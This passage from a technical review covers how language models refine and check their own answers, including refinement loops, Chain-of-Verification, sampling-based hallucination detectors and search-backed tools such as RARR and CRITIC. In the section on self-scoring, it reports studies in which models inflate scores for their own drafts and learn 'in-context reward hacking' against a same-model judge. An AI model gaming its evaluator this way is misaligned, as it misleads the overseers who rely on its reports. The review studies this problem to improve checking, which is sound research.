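| 2 | 76.3% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 63.4% |

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and its limit by *k* − *f*, here 0.85. The starting accuracy affects the size of the initial gap but not the limit.

The formula explains why good models are hard to improve in this way. A model that is right 95% of the time has nineteen right answers at risk for every wrong one it might fix. If it fixes 10% of its errors, it must keep about 99.5% of its right answers to avoid becoming less accurate. The formula also explains the results with an answer key, where *k* is 1 and the limit is therefore 100% for any model that sometimes fixes an error.

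Yang and colleagues tested the theory over five rounds with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets. They estimated *k* and *f* from a single round, and the accuracy they predicted for the other rounds closely matched the measured accuracy. The theory assumes that both values stay the same across rounds. This is more plausible in their experiments, where the model saw only its latest answer, than in Self-Refine, where it sees the whole history. Both values are also averages over many questions, so *f* may fall in later rounds if the loop fixes the easy errors first.

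### Do newer models do better?

Self-refinement can improve reasoning, contrary to the blanket claim that it makes reasoning worse. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where they thought a second pass might help, and tested newer models on them without an answer key. Pooled across models, accuracy or game scores rose on every benchmark, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

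They counted how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate *k* and *f*. The logic task is to find true or false values that satisfy a formula, and a model can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula. The exam is a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | First answer | After one rewrite | k | f | Limit |
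|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic | 78.6% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 99.5% | 9% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17% | 22% |

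The limits are rough because they extrapolate from one round, but the tasks differ greatly. On logic, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam, which depends most on specialist knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a quarter of its right answers, and its net gain of about one point was not statistically significant. DeepSeek V3.1 lost nearly two-thirds of its right answers on the exam and still gained overall because it had so few to begin with, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

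Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, may gain less from criticising and rewriting their answers because they already reread their work. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the small gains of the Gemini Pro models. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models often kept checking their answer to a maths problem after first reaching one, but the first answer largely determined whether the final one was right. They also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more useful.

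Two other studies support the same conclusion, but both are weak evidence. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) concludes that extra correction adds little to reasoning models, but it counts DeepSeek-V3 as one and didn't test the correction methods on DeepSeek-R1, the dedicated reasoning model. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that DeepSeek fixed 16.7% of its own maths errors, against 26.8% for the much weaker GPT-3.5, and suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. However, DeepSeek got 94% of the 500 problems right, so it had only about 30 errors and fixed about five, and a few more fixes would have brought it level with GPT-3.5.

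By contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports a method for maths in which repeated refinement kept correcting wrong answers and spoiled few right ones. Adding an explicit critique helped the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B most, raising its score from 55.6% to 58.0% on one set of 500 problems and from 0% to 6.67% (two problems out of 30) on a set of competition problems.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing ordinary hallucination. Six models, from very small ones to Gemini 2.0 Flash, had five rounds to revise their answers to questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. When the models answered in their own words, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two as they replaced misconceptions with facts. It then levelled off or fell, because the models changed more and more right answers to wrong ones in later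 rounds. When they chose from a list, they changed few answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

That early gain may come from facts the models had stored but at first failed to retrieve, a problem that Calderon and colleagues described. For example, a model that repeats a popular myth has often also been trained on text that corrects it.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that studies of models correcting themselves unaided had become rare. Almost every new system for refining answers took its criticism from outside the model, using a search, a program or a separate detector, for example.

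### Better writing, same facts

A rewrite can improve an answer without making it better grounded. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examined literary translation, where evaluators can score how well a text reads separately from whether it keeps the original's meaning. Refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It did much less for adequacy, the translators' term for preserving meaning, which is closely related to faithfulness. Where the models made changes also had little to do with where they were least confident. Chen and colleagues interpret the results to mean that refinement pulls a text towards the way the model would normally write, whatever the draft's faults.

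Making an answer more complete can make it less grounded. Suppose the feedback is that the Eiffel Tower answer includes too little about the tower itself, and the model adds three claims from memory about its height, lifts and rivets. A reader may well prefer the new version. But the leaflet supports only two of the eight claims, so factual precision against the leaflet falls from 40% to 25%, even if everything the model added is true. If the critic instead flags claim 5 as doubtful and the model deletes it, the answer becomes better grounded, and precision rises to 50%.

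Evaluators' preferences are weak evidence about hallucination because a person who compares two versions without checking sources will notice a clumsy sentence more readily than a wrong date.

### Why the model's own scores mislead

Many loops use the model's own rating of its drafts to decide which one to keep. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop with six models for up to ten rounds, accepting a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Translations started at zero and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, with a minimum score of −25.

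In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. It got this backwards:

| Version | GPT-4's translation | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First rewrite | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| Second rewrite | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

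By the second rewrite GPT-4 had given itself a perfect score, but the sentence still meant the opposite of the original.

The same thing happened in a larger test, in which a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from the first draft and the tenth round for each of three models. None had measurably improved, but the models' own scores exceeded the student's by a wider margin. The average gap grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

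The acceptance rule helps to explain this. The loop keeps any rewrite that scores higher, whether the text improved or the model misjudged it. After several rounds, the model is therefore likely to overrate the text that survives. LLM judges tend to favour their own output, and a loop like this one compounds that bias.

Criticising and rewriting its own texts helped GPT-3.5 on a task that required using about 30 given words. The share of texts that used all the words rose from around 2% to 20% by the fifth round, though the model's own estimate of that share rose much faster. Bias in favour of their own output was weaker in larger models and in models given accurate outside feedback.

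Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a related problem when one model both wrote and judged. They started with 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. In each of five rounds, one instance of the model scored the essay and suggested improvements, and another instance rewrote it. Both instances had the same marking guide. Human annotators also used this guide, but they saw each essay without its history.

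With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because the writer's edits come to suit the judge's mistakes even though the model's weights don't change. Human scores kept rising with the judge's on only one part of the guide, grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, they levelled off after one round or fell.

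The shared history mattered most. A second GPT-3.5 judge, with the same instructions but no record of the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge in the loop were given different numbers of past rounds. Starting a fresh session for each critique, with only the current draft and its sources, may therefore help.

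GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem, and its scores from human raters recovered in the later rounds. Both studies used models from 2023 and early 2024 and found that stronger models did better, so the effect may well be smaller in current models. But when a model gives its own answer a higher score after rewriting it, that is still poor evidence that the answer has improved.

### When to stop

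A fixed number of rounds rewrites good answers along with bad ones. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule that decides separately for each answer and allows for mistakes by both the verifier and the model that makes the repairs. They designed it for plans in code, maths and tool use, but the reasoning carries over to other answers. It needs four rates:

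- how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer
- how often the verifier rejects a right answer
- how often a repair fixes a wrong answer, which is *f* in the formula above
- how often a repair spoils a right answer, which is 1 − *k*

The system runs the verifier on the same answer several times and uses the votes to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It stops if that probability has reached f / (1 − k + f), and otherwise starts a repair. Below this threshold, which equals the limit in Yang and colleagues' theory, another repair is more likely to help than to harm.

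The earlier values give a threshold of 67%. Suppose the model is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the verifier accepts an answer in all three checks, Bayes' rule gives about a 96% chance that the answer is right, so the loop should stop. If it accepts twice and rejects once, the chance is about 56%, so a repair is worth trying, although a simple majority rule would keep the answer unchanged.

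On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, the method ended with 60.6 percentage points more valid answers than five compulsory rounds, and used only 0.72 repairs per problem on average. Much of this gain may come from avoiding harmful repairs, since many problems received none. In some of the researchers' measurements, up to 94% of the valid plans that were repaired became invalid.

They also warn that the verifier's acceptance rate can rise while the share of valid answers falls. In their model, this can happen when the verifier's error rates change between rounds, for example if the rewrites increasingly contain flaws the verifier misses, as they did in the essay experiment. A loop that stops when the verifier accepts an answer could then return one worse than the first draft.

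The system can estimate the verifier's error rates from the pattern of repeated votes, but it needs up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after repair to estimate the other two rates. If the verifier can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, these estimates become unreliable. For that case, Wu and colleagues provide a more cautious rule, which keeps the current answer unless the verifier's votes favour the new one by a sufficient margin.

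The calculation also treats each vote as independent evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that repeated votes may be correlated. This is a serious weakness when the same model generates and verifies the answer. If the model has strongly learned a false date, it may accept that date in all three votes, and the rule will then treat the date as almost certainly correct.

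## Do separate verification questions or repeated sampling find errors that rereading misses?

A model that rereads its own draft can easily repeat the mistakes in it. Chain-of-Verification tries to avoid this by asking the model separate questions about its claims, in prompts that leave out the draft. Sampling methods have the model answer the original question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Both approaches can catch errors that rereading misses, but neither brings in outside information, so they fail when the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time.

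### How Chain-of-Verification works

Models often get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when someone asks about that fact alone. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this gap. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT to name some politicians born in New York, and one model carries out all four steps:

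1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual. Its list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer.** The model answers the questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. **Revise.** The model reads the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a new list. Trump stays, and Clinton and Bloomberg go.

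The method works best if the model can't see the draft while it answers the questions in step 3. Otherwise it may simply copy the error it is supposed to find. The researchers compared four versions:

- **Joint:** one prompt produces both the questions and their answers, with the draft still in the context.
- **Two-step:** one prompt writes the questions, and a second answers them all without the draft.
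- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, which contains neither the draft nor the other questions.
- **Factor+revise:** the model answers as in the factored version, and an extra prompt for each question then compares the answer with the original claim. It labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent before the model rewrites the text.

A yes-or-no verification question has to state the draft's claim, and the model may agree with it even when it is wrong. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 as the birthday of Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, and in the same reply said he was born at a hospital in Washington. On a set of 55 difficult list questions, the factored version reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19%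 with yes-or-no questions. In the joint version, where the model could see the draft anyway, both kinds gave 15%. With so few questions, these differences are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the examples.

The comparison in factor+revise can also go wrong if a verification question doesn't quite match the claim, because the model may then delete something true. In the paper's example, a draft gives 1845 as the year the United States annexed Texas, the verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the model answers 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency that the step should detect, but both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between.

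The experiments used Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. The researchers scored the biographies with the automatic version of FActScore, which measures factual precision against Wikipedia. The last two columns below are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the score by the number of claims.

| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
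| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | about 9.3 | about 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | about 7.8 | about 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | about 7.5 | about 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | about 8.8 | about 3.5 |

Hiding the draft and separating the questions raised the joint version's score by 2.9 points. The explicit comparison added another 7.7, so it mattered more on this task. Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported claims and lost only about half a supported claim per biography.

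### How much of the gain is deletion?

Shortening alone doesn't account for the higher score, although the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3 and saying less can raise factual precision. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's long biographies to ten sentences, its FActScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. The results on the list questions show how much of the gain comes from deleting false claims.

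"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tested Llama on 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and counted a name as right if Wikidata, a public database of facts, listed that person. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right, but when the model answered a separate question about each name, it was right about 70% of the time. The separate questions are easier because they name a person and ask for a birthplace, while the draft requires the model to recall people born in a given city. The method can work here because the model often has the birthplace stored but fails to use it when writing the list.

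| Version | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step version cut the number of wrong names by 77% and the number of right ones by 36%, so the whole gain in precision on these questions came from deleting names. The deletion was selective, since deleting names at random would have left precision at 17%. The final lists averaged 0.38 right names each, so at least 62% of them contained no right names.

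About as many correct names are lost as you would expect from the model's error rate on the verification questions. If the model gives a wrong birthplace 30% of the time, about 30% of the people who belong on the list will seem to have been born elsewhere and be removed.

The model mostly deletes answers here because the answer to a verification question rarely supplies a replacement. If it learns that Clinton was born in Chicago, it can remove her from the list, but it doesn't learn the name of another New Yorker. A wrong date is easier to fix because the answer to "When did this happen?" is also the correction. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the model must have added right answers or corrected wrong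 ones.

These figures come from one 2023 model, and a stronger model may have fewer errors of this kind left to find. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) reran Chain-of-Verification on newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, but they measured creativity in programming and storytelling. The method generally made the output more varied, which is little evidence about whether it still makes answers more accurate.

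### Comparing an answer with fresh samples

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this variation to look for errors. Fresh answers should repeat facts the model has learned, so a claim that changes between them may be a guess.

To check an answer, SelfCheckGPT generates 20 more answers to the same prompt, with more randomness. In the best-performing version, a language model then checks each sentence of the original answer against each sample and outputs "yes" if the sample supports it or "no" if it doesn't. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence with 15 "no" and 5 "yes" outputs scores 0.75, which makes it more suspect than one that scores 0.1.

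Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked wrong sentences above right ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, but a random ranking would score 73.0 because so many of the sentences were wrong. In a harder test, they excluded passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented and looked only for seriously wrong sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking. The same method scored 65.3 when it compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples.

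The check takes a lot of computation. A passage had about eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 samples takes about 160 yes-or-no prompts, on top of generating the samples. Four samples ranked whole passages almost as well as 20, with the correlation with human scores falling from 78.3% to 76.5%. A version that used a small classifier to look for contradictions needed less computation and was nearly as accurate.

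SelfCheckGPT can also mistake a rarely mentioned fact for a false one. Suppose an introduction to the Eiffel Tower includes a true sentence about its lifts. If most of the 20 fresh introductions don't mention the lifts, the sentence gets little support and therefore a high score, even if the model would always describe the lifts correctly when asked. Asking a specific question about each claim avoids this problem.

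### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely a model's answers to a question differ in meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group.
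3. A formula turns the sizes of the groups into a single number, the semantic entropy.

If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full version works out P(c) from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Many commercial models don't reveal these, so there is also a simpler version in which P(c) is the share of the samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

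Suppose a model answers the question "For which year's World's Fair did Eiffel's company build the tower?" ten times. Seven answers give 1889, two give 1900 and one gives 1878. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The table compares this with other possible results. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by its largest possible value, here ln 10, to get a score between 0 and 1.

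| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All give 1889 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven give 1889, two 1900, one 1878 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Five give 1889, five 1900 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| All give different years | 2.30 | 1 |
| All give 1900 | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about a question, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement. In the second row, the entropy is 0.80 whether the draft gave 1889 or 1900, but SelfCheckGPT would score the 1889 draft 0.3 and the 1900 draft 0.8. A system can therefore use semantic entropy to identify risky questions, but it needs another way to choose the answer.

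Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple maths, with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy calculated from exact wording averaged 0.69, because it also counts harmless differences in phrasing as uncertainty. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true averaged 0.70.

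For longer texts, the researchers split 21 GPT-4 biographies into 150 claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim might answer, GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly marked the question as uncertain.

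In a broader test, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on 17 datasets that ranged from trivia to summaries, code and tool use. The full comparison used four Llama and Qwen models. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. Access to a model's internal signals raised the best achievable score but didn't make a detector reliably better. Gathering the evidence, which for sampling methods means generating extra answers, often took most of the running time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as right or wrong, so its mistakes may have affected the comparison.

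### Errors that repeat

All of these methods can miss an error that the model repeats, because they assume that wrong answers vary and correct answers stay the same. *HalluScan* even describes low semantic entropy as suggesting "factual grounding". But in the last row of the entropy table, a model that gives the wrong date, 1900, ten times gets the same perfect score as one that gives the correct date, 1889, ten times.

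Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and added 15 random samples. If the answer was wrong and all the samples meant the same thing, they counted a self-consistent error. If any sample differed, they counted an inconsistent one. They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. These are the AUROC results for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions:

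| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier, combined with one trained on a second model's internal state | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. The low scores follow almost automatically from how the researchers defined consistent errors, as wrong answers on which all the samples agreed. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples, so it can't detect these errors. It can even do worse than chance, because the model's right answers sometimes vary.

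The other detectors don't rely on disagreement between samples, so their results are more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true and using classifiers trained on its internal state also worked less well on consistent errors. All of these measures therefore tend to detect fewer signs of uncertainty when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

Consistent errors may also become a larger share of the total as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current ones. Tan and colleagues also used a fairly low randomness setting for sampling, and some errors that looked consistent might have varied at the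 higher setting that Farquhar and colleagues used.

An invented example shows why this would make sampling less useful. Suppose a system withholds every answer that a sampling check flags. The check catches 80% of inconsistent errors and no consistent ones, and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. Two models each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 850 |
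| Inconsistent errors | 200 | 50 |
| Consistent errors | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 160 | 40 |
| Right answers withheld | 70 | 85 |
| Accuracy before the check | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the answers that pass | 82% | 87% |

The check withholds more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones for the weaker model, but the reverse for the stronger model, whose accuracy rises by only about two points. A less sensitive threshold would withhold fewer right answers, but no threshold would catch the 100 consistent errors. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), which proposes training models to verify themselves, reports a similar problem in practice with its self-consistency baseline, which reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining and so lost many right answers too.

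Chain-of-Verification also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the model has learned that Bloomberg was born in New York, it will put him on the list and then give New York as his birthplace, even when it can't see the draft. A different model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. This is why adding a second model's internal state improved their classifier.

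### Errors within longer answers

An error can also become consistent while the model is writing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in each run. Chakrabarti argues that the first claim starts as a guess among several possibilities, but once the model has written it down, later claims build on it with little apparent uncertainty.

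There were also more later claims (10,900) than first errors (2,858), though much of that imbalance comes from the smallest model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was only about two to one. Both groups are false claims, so the lower entropy of the later ones doesn't prove that a detector would mistake them for true claims. The paper is a single-author preprint and the models are small, so its statement that this kind of error is "invisible to the model itself" goes further than these figures support. If the effect is real, though, a system should check the first doubtful claim in an answer most carefully and then recheck whatever depends on it, preferably with questions that don't repeat the claim.

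### What each check can catch

The Eiffel Tower answer shows that a check's result depends on what its prompt contains. In claim 2, the model gave 1900, although the leaflet says 1889. If this was a slip, most fresh answers will give 1889, so both repeated sampling and a separate verification question have a good chance of finding the error.

Claim 3, that the tower is made of steel, comes from the leaflet. If every sample starts from the same leaflet, most will probably repeat "steel", and their agreement will show only that the model copies reliably. A factored verification question leaves the leaflet out, so if the model has learned that the tower is wrought iron, its answer may expose the mistake. But if the user wanted a faithful summary of the leaflet, the check would replace a faithful claim with one that the leaflet contradicts.

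For claim 5, about the artists' letter in *Le Temps*, the outcome depends on what the model has learned. If it hasn't reliably learned what the letter said, its sampled answers may vary between praise and protest, which would show that the claim is doubtful. If it answers correctly when asked directly about the letter, Chain-of-Verification can correct the sentence. If it has learned that the artists welcomed the tower, every sample and verification answer may repeat the error, and only an outside source, such as the letter itself, can reveal it.

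## How much does checking against outside sources add?

A model that has learned a false date may repeat it in every sample and every answer to a verification question, but a search can find a page with the right one. In 2023 experiments with ChatGPT, most of the improvement from having the model criticise and rewrite its factual answers came from search. The gain depends on which page the system finds and how accurately it judges whether the page supports the claim.

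### Retrieval before and after writing

A system can retrieve documents before the model writes, so the model can draw on them, or afterwards, so a verifier can check the draft against them. The first approach is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of ways to support generated text with evidence, found that 58% of the approaches that use external evidence retrieved it before writing and 18% afterwards. In most of the rest, the evidence came with the task, as when a user supplies a document to summarise.

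Text written from retrieved documents still needs checking, because the model can ignore the documents, contradict them or add claims of its own. Retrieving documents after drafting works on text from any model and allows a separate search for each claim. But it covers only what the draft mentions, so it won't reveal important omissions.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared models that cite sources as they write with systems that add or verify citations afterwards. Across four datasets, they found a trade-off between how much of an answer had citations and how often those citations were correct. They recommend citing afterwards in fields such as medicine and law, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Citation quality depended mainly on retrieval in both approaches.

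### RARR: research a finished text, then edit it

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that takes a finished text, looks for evidence and changes as little as possible. It uses PaLM, a Google language model of that year, for most of the work. One example in its prompts is a text which says that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes:

1. The model writes questions about each point in the text, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
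2. For each question, the system fetches five web pages through Google, cuts them into overlapping passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant one. Here the passage says that the nostrils switch about every two hours.
3. The model works out how the text and the passage would each answer the question. If the answers agree, the text stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words at fault and rewrites them, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". The system rejects very large edits.

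The user also gets up to five of the passages as evidence.

Human annotators judged what share of sentences the evidence fully supported, before and after editing. The researchers also measured how much of the original text survived, because an editor could reach 100% support by replacing the whole answer with a page it had found. This score is zero if an edit changes what the text was meant to convey, and otherwise falls as more characters change. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing model trained on single sentences from Wikipedia.

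| Text | Supported before | Supported after RARR | Preserved by RARR | Supported after EFEC | Preserved by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6% | 51.7% | 3.8% |
| Replies in conversation by LaMDA, another Google model | 13.2% | 28.3% | 78.1% | 48.7% | 23.7% |

EFEC's higher support came largely from cutting a passage down to one sentence. RARR kept most of the text, but in all three groups more than half of the sentences still lacked full support, though some of these, such as "I agree", need no source. Better editing could have supported much more of the text. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand, they achieved full support with a preservation score of 88%.

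Although the edited texts were better supported, they did not always lead to more accurate answers. Accuracy rose by roughly 5% on the factual questions but fell slightly on the reasoning questions.

### CRITIC: the same loop with and without the tool

The comparison in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) shows most directly what a search adds. The model first reasons out an answer from memory. It is then asked what is wrong with the answer, and checks whether it is plausible and whether it is true. To check whether it is true, the model writes Google queries, reads an extract of at most 400 characters from the top page and may search again. It then writes a new answer. The cycle runs for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

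The version without the tool used the same prompts, but the model had to generate the evidence from memory. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly matched the answer key, with 500 questions per test. AmbigNQ and TriviaQA test general knowledge, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts.

| Model and test | First answer | Criticism without search | Criticism with search |
|---|---|---|---|
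| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), AmbigNQ | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), TriviaQA | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), HotpotQA | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

ChatGPT's scores rose by an average of about 1.5 points when it criticized its answers from memory, and by about 6.7 when it used search to do so. Search helped least on TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already knew most of the answers. A majority vote over ten sampled answers did just as well there without search, at 75.4%.

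The order of searching and answering also mattered. Gou and colleagues gave the same search tool to ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it works out its first answer. With ChatGPT, ReAct scored 63.7% on TriviaQA, about nine points below the model's score when answering from memory. Applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers raised the score to 75.5%. A weak search result can therefore reduce accuracy more when the model bases its answer on that result than when it already has an answer to compare with it.

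Search also improved the detection of wrong answers. When ChatGPT rated its own answers, its ratings separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 across the three tests. With CRITIC's evidence, the AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.83. Measuring agreement among 20 samples scored close to CRITIC on AmbigNQ, at 0.76, and matched it on HotpotQA, at 0.83.

The answer key makes some of the gains hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples of a corrected falsehood, the question was which screenwriter of *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. CRITIC changed the first answer, David Diamond, to David Weissman, which matched the key. But the search results named both men as writers of both films, so the first answer was also right. In a manual review of HotpotQA answers, about half of those the automatic score marked wrong after CRITIC were acceptable or had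 faulty keys. In the same review, hallucination accounted for 36% of the answers marked wrong before CRITIC and 7% of those marked wrong after it. Another 10% of those marked wrong after CRITIC were right answers that it had changed to wrong ones.

For maths problems, the outside source was a Python interpreter, which ran the model's program and returned the result or an error message. ChatGPT's score on the school maths test GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter, but it also rose to 77.0% without it. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. CRITIC fixed 57% of the programs that gave absurd results, such as a negative number where none was possible, but only 27% of those with a hidden error in reasoning.

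### Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

Once a system has a passage, it must check whether the passage supports the claim. Researchers call this support entailment, meaning that a reader who accepts the passage would also accept the claim. The check can be done by a prompted large language model or by a much smaller model trained only for this task.

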